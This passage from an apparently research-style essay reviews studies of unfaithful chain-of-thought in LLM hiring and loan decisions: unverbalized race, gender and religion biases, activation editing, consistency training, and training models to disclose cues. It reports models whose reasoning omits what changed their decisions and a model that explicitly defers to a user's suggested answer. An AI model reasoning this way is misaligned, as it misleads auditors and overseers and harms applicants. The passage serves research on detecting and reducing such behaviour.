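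Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined the reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote before answering, for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of that reasoning mentioned either.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases. A language model suggests features that might matter, such as religion or writing style, and writes two versions of each application that differ only in that feature. Let D⁺ be the number of applications that succeed only with the feature and D⁻ the number that succeed only without it. The feature counts as an unverbalized bias if two things hold:

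- D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain.
- The model cites the feature in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and an acceptable risk in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, or about 90 extra approvals. Deleting or softening a phrase in either explanation could not reveal this bias, because it is visible only when the two are compared.

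Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found that each had at least one bias its reasoning didn't mention. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer of these because its reasoning often mentioned race, sometimes only to dismiss it as irrelevant. A rewriter trained to remove references to race from explanations would delete these remarks, which are one of the few clues an auditor has.

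The bias can go in either direction. All the race and gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women and minorities. But Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that five models estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for men than for women with the same work history. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models and reported that the direction reversed between model generations. An auditor who checks only for discrimination against women could therefore miss a bias against men, and vice versa.

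Keita and colleagues also had the models write a short rationale for each candidate. The rationales described women with more adjectives for warmth and fewer for agency, mostly because the models repeated descriptions that the researchers had put in the résumés. A rewriter could even out the adjectives, but the difference in salary would remain.

To change the decisions themselves, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations. In simplified notation, with one attribute and one layer of the model, the edit is

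v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Here v is the activation vector, u is a direction of length 1 that separates two groups, such as men and women, and b is the midpoint between the groups' average positions along u. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, so u no longer distinguishes the groups. For example, if the midpoint is 1 and an applicant's position along u is 3, the edit subtracts 2u.

This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in four open models. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it.

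### Training on reasoning without the cue

Much of the research on unfaithful explanations uses "bias" more broadly, to mean anything irrelevant that pulls a model towards an answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem using multiple-choice questions. In one test, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". Models tended to choose "(A)" for the new question too, and wrote reasoning to support it without mentioning the pattern. A user's suggestion that a certain answer was right had a similar effect.

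*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a biased prompt reversing a model's reasoning. When asked how oil spills affect plants, GPT-3.5 output an explanation that oil reduces the supply of nutrients. When the prompt favoured another answer, the explanation was that oil breaks down and increases the supply. Each explanation sounds plausible alone, so someone who read only the second would have little reason to suspect that the prompt had influenced it.

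Their training method has three steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains no misleading cue, and a program saves the reasoning and the answer.
2. The program adds a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. It picks the suggested option at random, so the suggestion is sometimes right.
3. The model learns to give the saved reasoning in response to the question with the cue.

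The method doesn't need correct answers or human explanations. Like detoxification training, it uses pairs of inputs and preferred outputs, but each preferred output is new reasoning with its own answer, so the answer can change along with the explanation.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, the user's suggestion, and tested it on different tasks with nine kinds of cue. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. If the model picks that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 15% without it, the score is 25. They scored the "Are you sure?" cue and the order of options by how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on its own answers to ordinary questions.

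| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the cue used in training fell by 86%, and the average effect of the other eight cues fell by 37%. The control reduced these effects by 28% and 12%, so it accounts for some of the drop. Training barely reduced the effect of option order, perhaps because there is no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore. It also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question.

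The trained model doesn't disclose cues more often. Before training, it mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the answers that went along with it, and after training in none. Its explanations become more faithful because cues influence its answers less, which is better than disclosure when it works. When a cue still affects an answer, the explanation is no more likely to mention it than before.

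Someone could apply the method to hiring by training a model to give the same reasoning for a résumé whether the name on it is Daniel, Danielle, or missing. This requires a résumé with no sign of gender, but a college or club can reveal gender even when the name is removed. Chua and colleagues list the need for a prompt without the biasing cue as a limitation of the method.

### Rewriting an explanation to disclose a cue

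In most of this research a rewriter takes something out of a text. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used rewriting to put the missing influence into the explanation. They describe an earlier method, verbalization fine-tuning, in which a language model rewrites reasoning so that it mentions a cue that a monitor had missed, and the original model then trains on the result. Their own method adds a test of whether the rewrite is informative:

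1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and answers it again without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
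4. Training makes the successful rewrite more likely and the misleading original less likely.

The simulator's prediction also guards against reasoning that falsely attributes an answer to bias. If the model would have given the same answer without the professor's opinion, reasoning that attributes the answer to that opinion will lead the simulator to the wrong prediction.

In one test, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the matter was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that most people would call the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no again. The explanation now acknowledged the user's influence, but the model still deferred to the user. Hase and Potts intended this,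 because their method is meant to make the reasoning accurate without deciding which influences are legitimate.

They scored the explanations by how well they revealed a cue's influence:

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised).

Calling every answer influenced would score 0, because none of the uninfluenced answers would be recognised. Detecting half the influenced answers and recognising 98% of the others would score √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.7. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On one set, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

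Rewriting was an important part of the method. A version that relied on rewards alone took more than ten hours to reach the score that rewriting reached in two, and it scored about 67% on unfamiliar cues, compared with 81% with rewriting. In the researchers' own comparison, the full method improved the score by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning improved it by 5.

For cues that argued against an answer, the method raised the score only from 53% to 57%. When the simulator had to predict answers to related questions instead of the same question without a cue, its accuracy improved by about two points. The cues were also artificial and strong, changing 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on one benchmark. The results may not carry over to hiring, where a name on a résumé has a much smaller effect and nobody presents it as a reason.

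A detoxification rewriter could undo this work. If a model learned to write "I am rejecting him partly because he is a man", a rewriter that removed prejudice would probably delete "partly because he is a man", which is the most useful part of the sentence. An employer who used both the model and the rewriter would need to store the original explanation or exempt such disclosures from rewriting.

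### A test of transfer

A search found no study that ran a detoxification rewriter on biased explanations. Wu and colleagues deleted biased steps without paraphrasing them, and Bauer and colleagues used untrained models on passages from Reddit. A direct test would need explanations whose real causes the researchers know.

One way to get them is to plant the bias. To check their own method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B instructions to favour or disfavour certain features, and told it either to state the bias in its reasoning or to hide it. The same technique could produce openly prejudiced hiring explanations, unfaithful ones, and ordinary ones from a model without such instructions. The test could then proceed in four steps:

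1. Use the same rewriters as in the experiment proposed for biased statements: the ones trained on toxic or biased pairs, and the prompted general model. None of them should see a hiring explanation during training.
2. Have the screening model judge each résumé several times with the applicant's apparent gender or race swapped, because a model can give different answers to the same request.
3. Run every rewriter on the same explanations, which should cover jobs, groups and screening models that appear in none of the training data.
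4. Have people rate the rewrites without knowing which system wrote them.

To measure removal, raters would say whether the text still expresses a prejudice. To measure whether the meaning is kept, they should rate the job-related reasons and the prejudiced reason separately instead of giving one similarity score for both. A good rewrite keeps the job-related reasons, but a rewrite that drops the prejudiced reason may hide what happened.

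The third measure is whether readers can still predict the model's behaviour. They would see a résumé, the decision and one version of the explanation, and predict the decision on the same résumé with the gender or race swapped. The researchers should choose cases so that the decision changes in half of them, which puts guessing at 50%. Another group would make the predictions without any explanation. The share of useful information that a rewrite destroys is then

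(A_original − A_rewrite) / (A_original − A_none),

where each A is the readers' accuracy with that version. If readers are right 80% of the time with the original explanations, 55% with the rewrites and 50% with none, the rewriter has destroyed 25 / 30, or 83%, of what the explanations revealed. The formula only makes sense for explanations that helped readers in the first place, so it suits the openly prejudiced ones.

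Three possible rewrites of the remark about Daniel show why removal and prediction need separate scores. The last column assumes that his sex affected the decision.

| Rewrite | Prejudice removed | Readers can predict the decision on Danielle |
|---|---|---|
| Men are rarely good listeners, so I would not interview him. (unchanged) | No | Yes |
| He may not suit a job that involves a lot of listening, so I would not interview him. | Yes | Probably not |
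| I would not interview him. This decision relied on a generalisation about men. | Yes | Yes |

The third version drops the insult but keeps the cause. A rewriter trained on ParaDetox would probably write something like the second version, if it edited the remark at all. A general model might produce the third if prompted to.

None of the rewriters should improve readers' predictions on the unfaithful explanations, because the rewriters are given only the text. Adding "this decision relied on the applicant's sex" to every explanation would seem to help with the unfaithful ones, but it would mislead readers about the ordinary decisions. A rewriter could disclose this reliably only if it were also given the screening model's decision on the swapped résumé.
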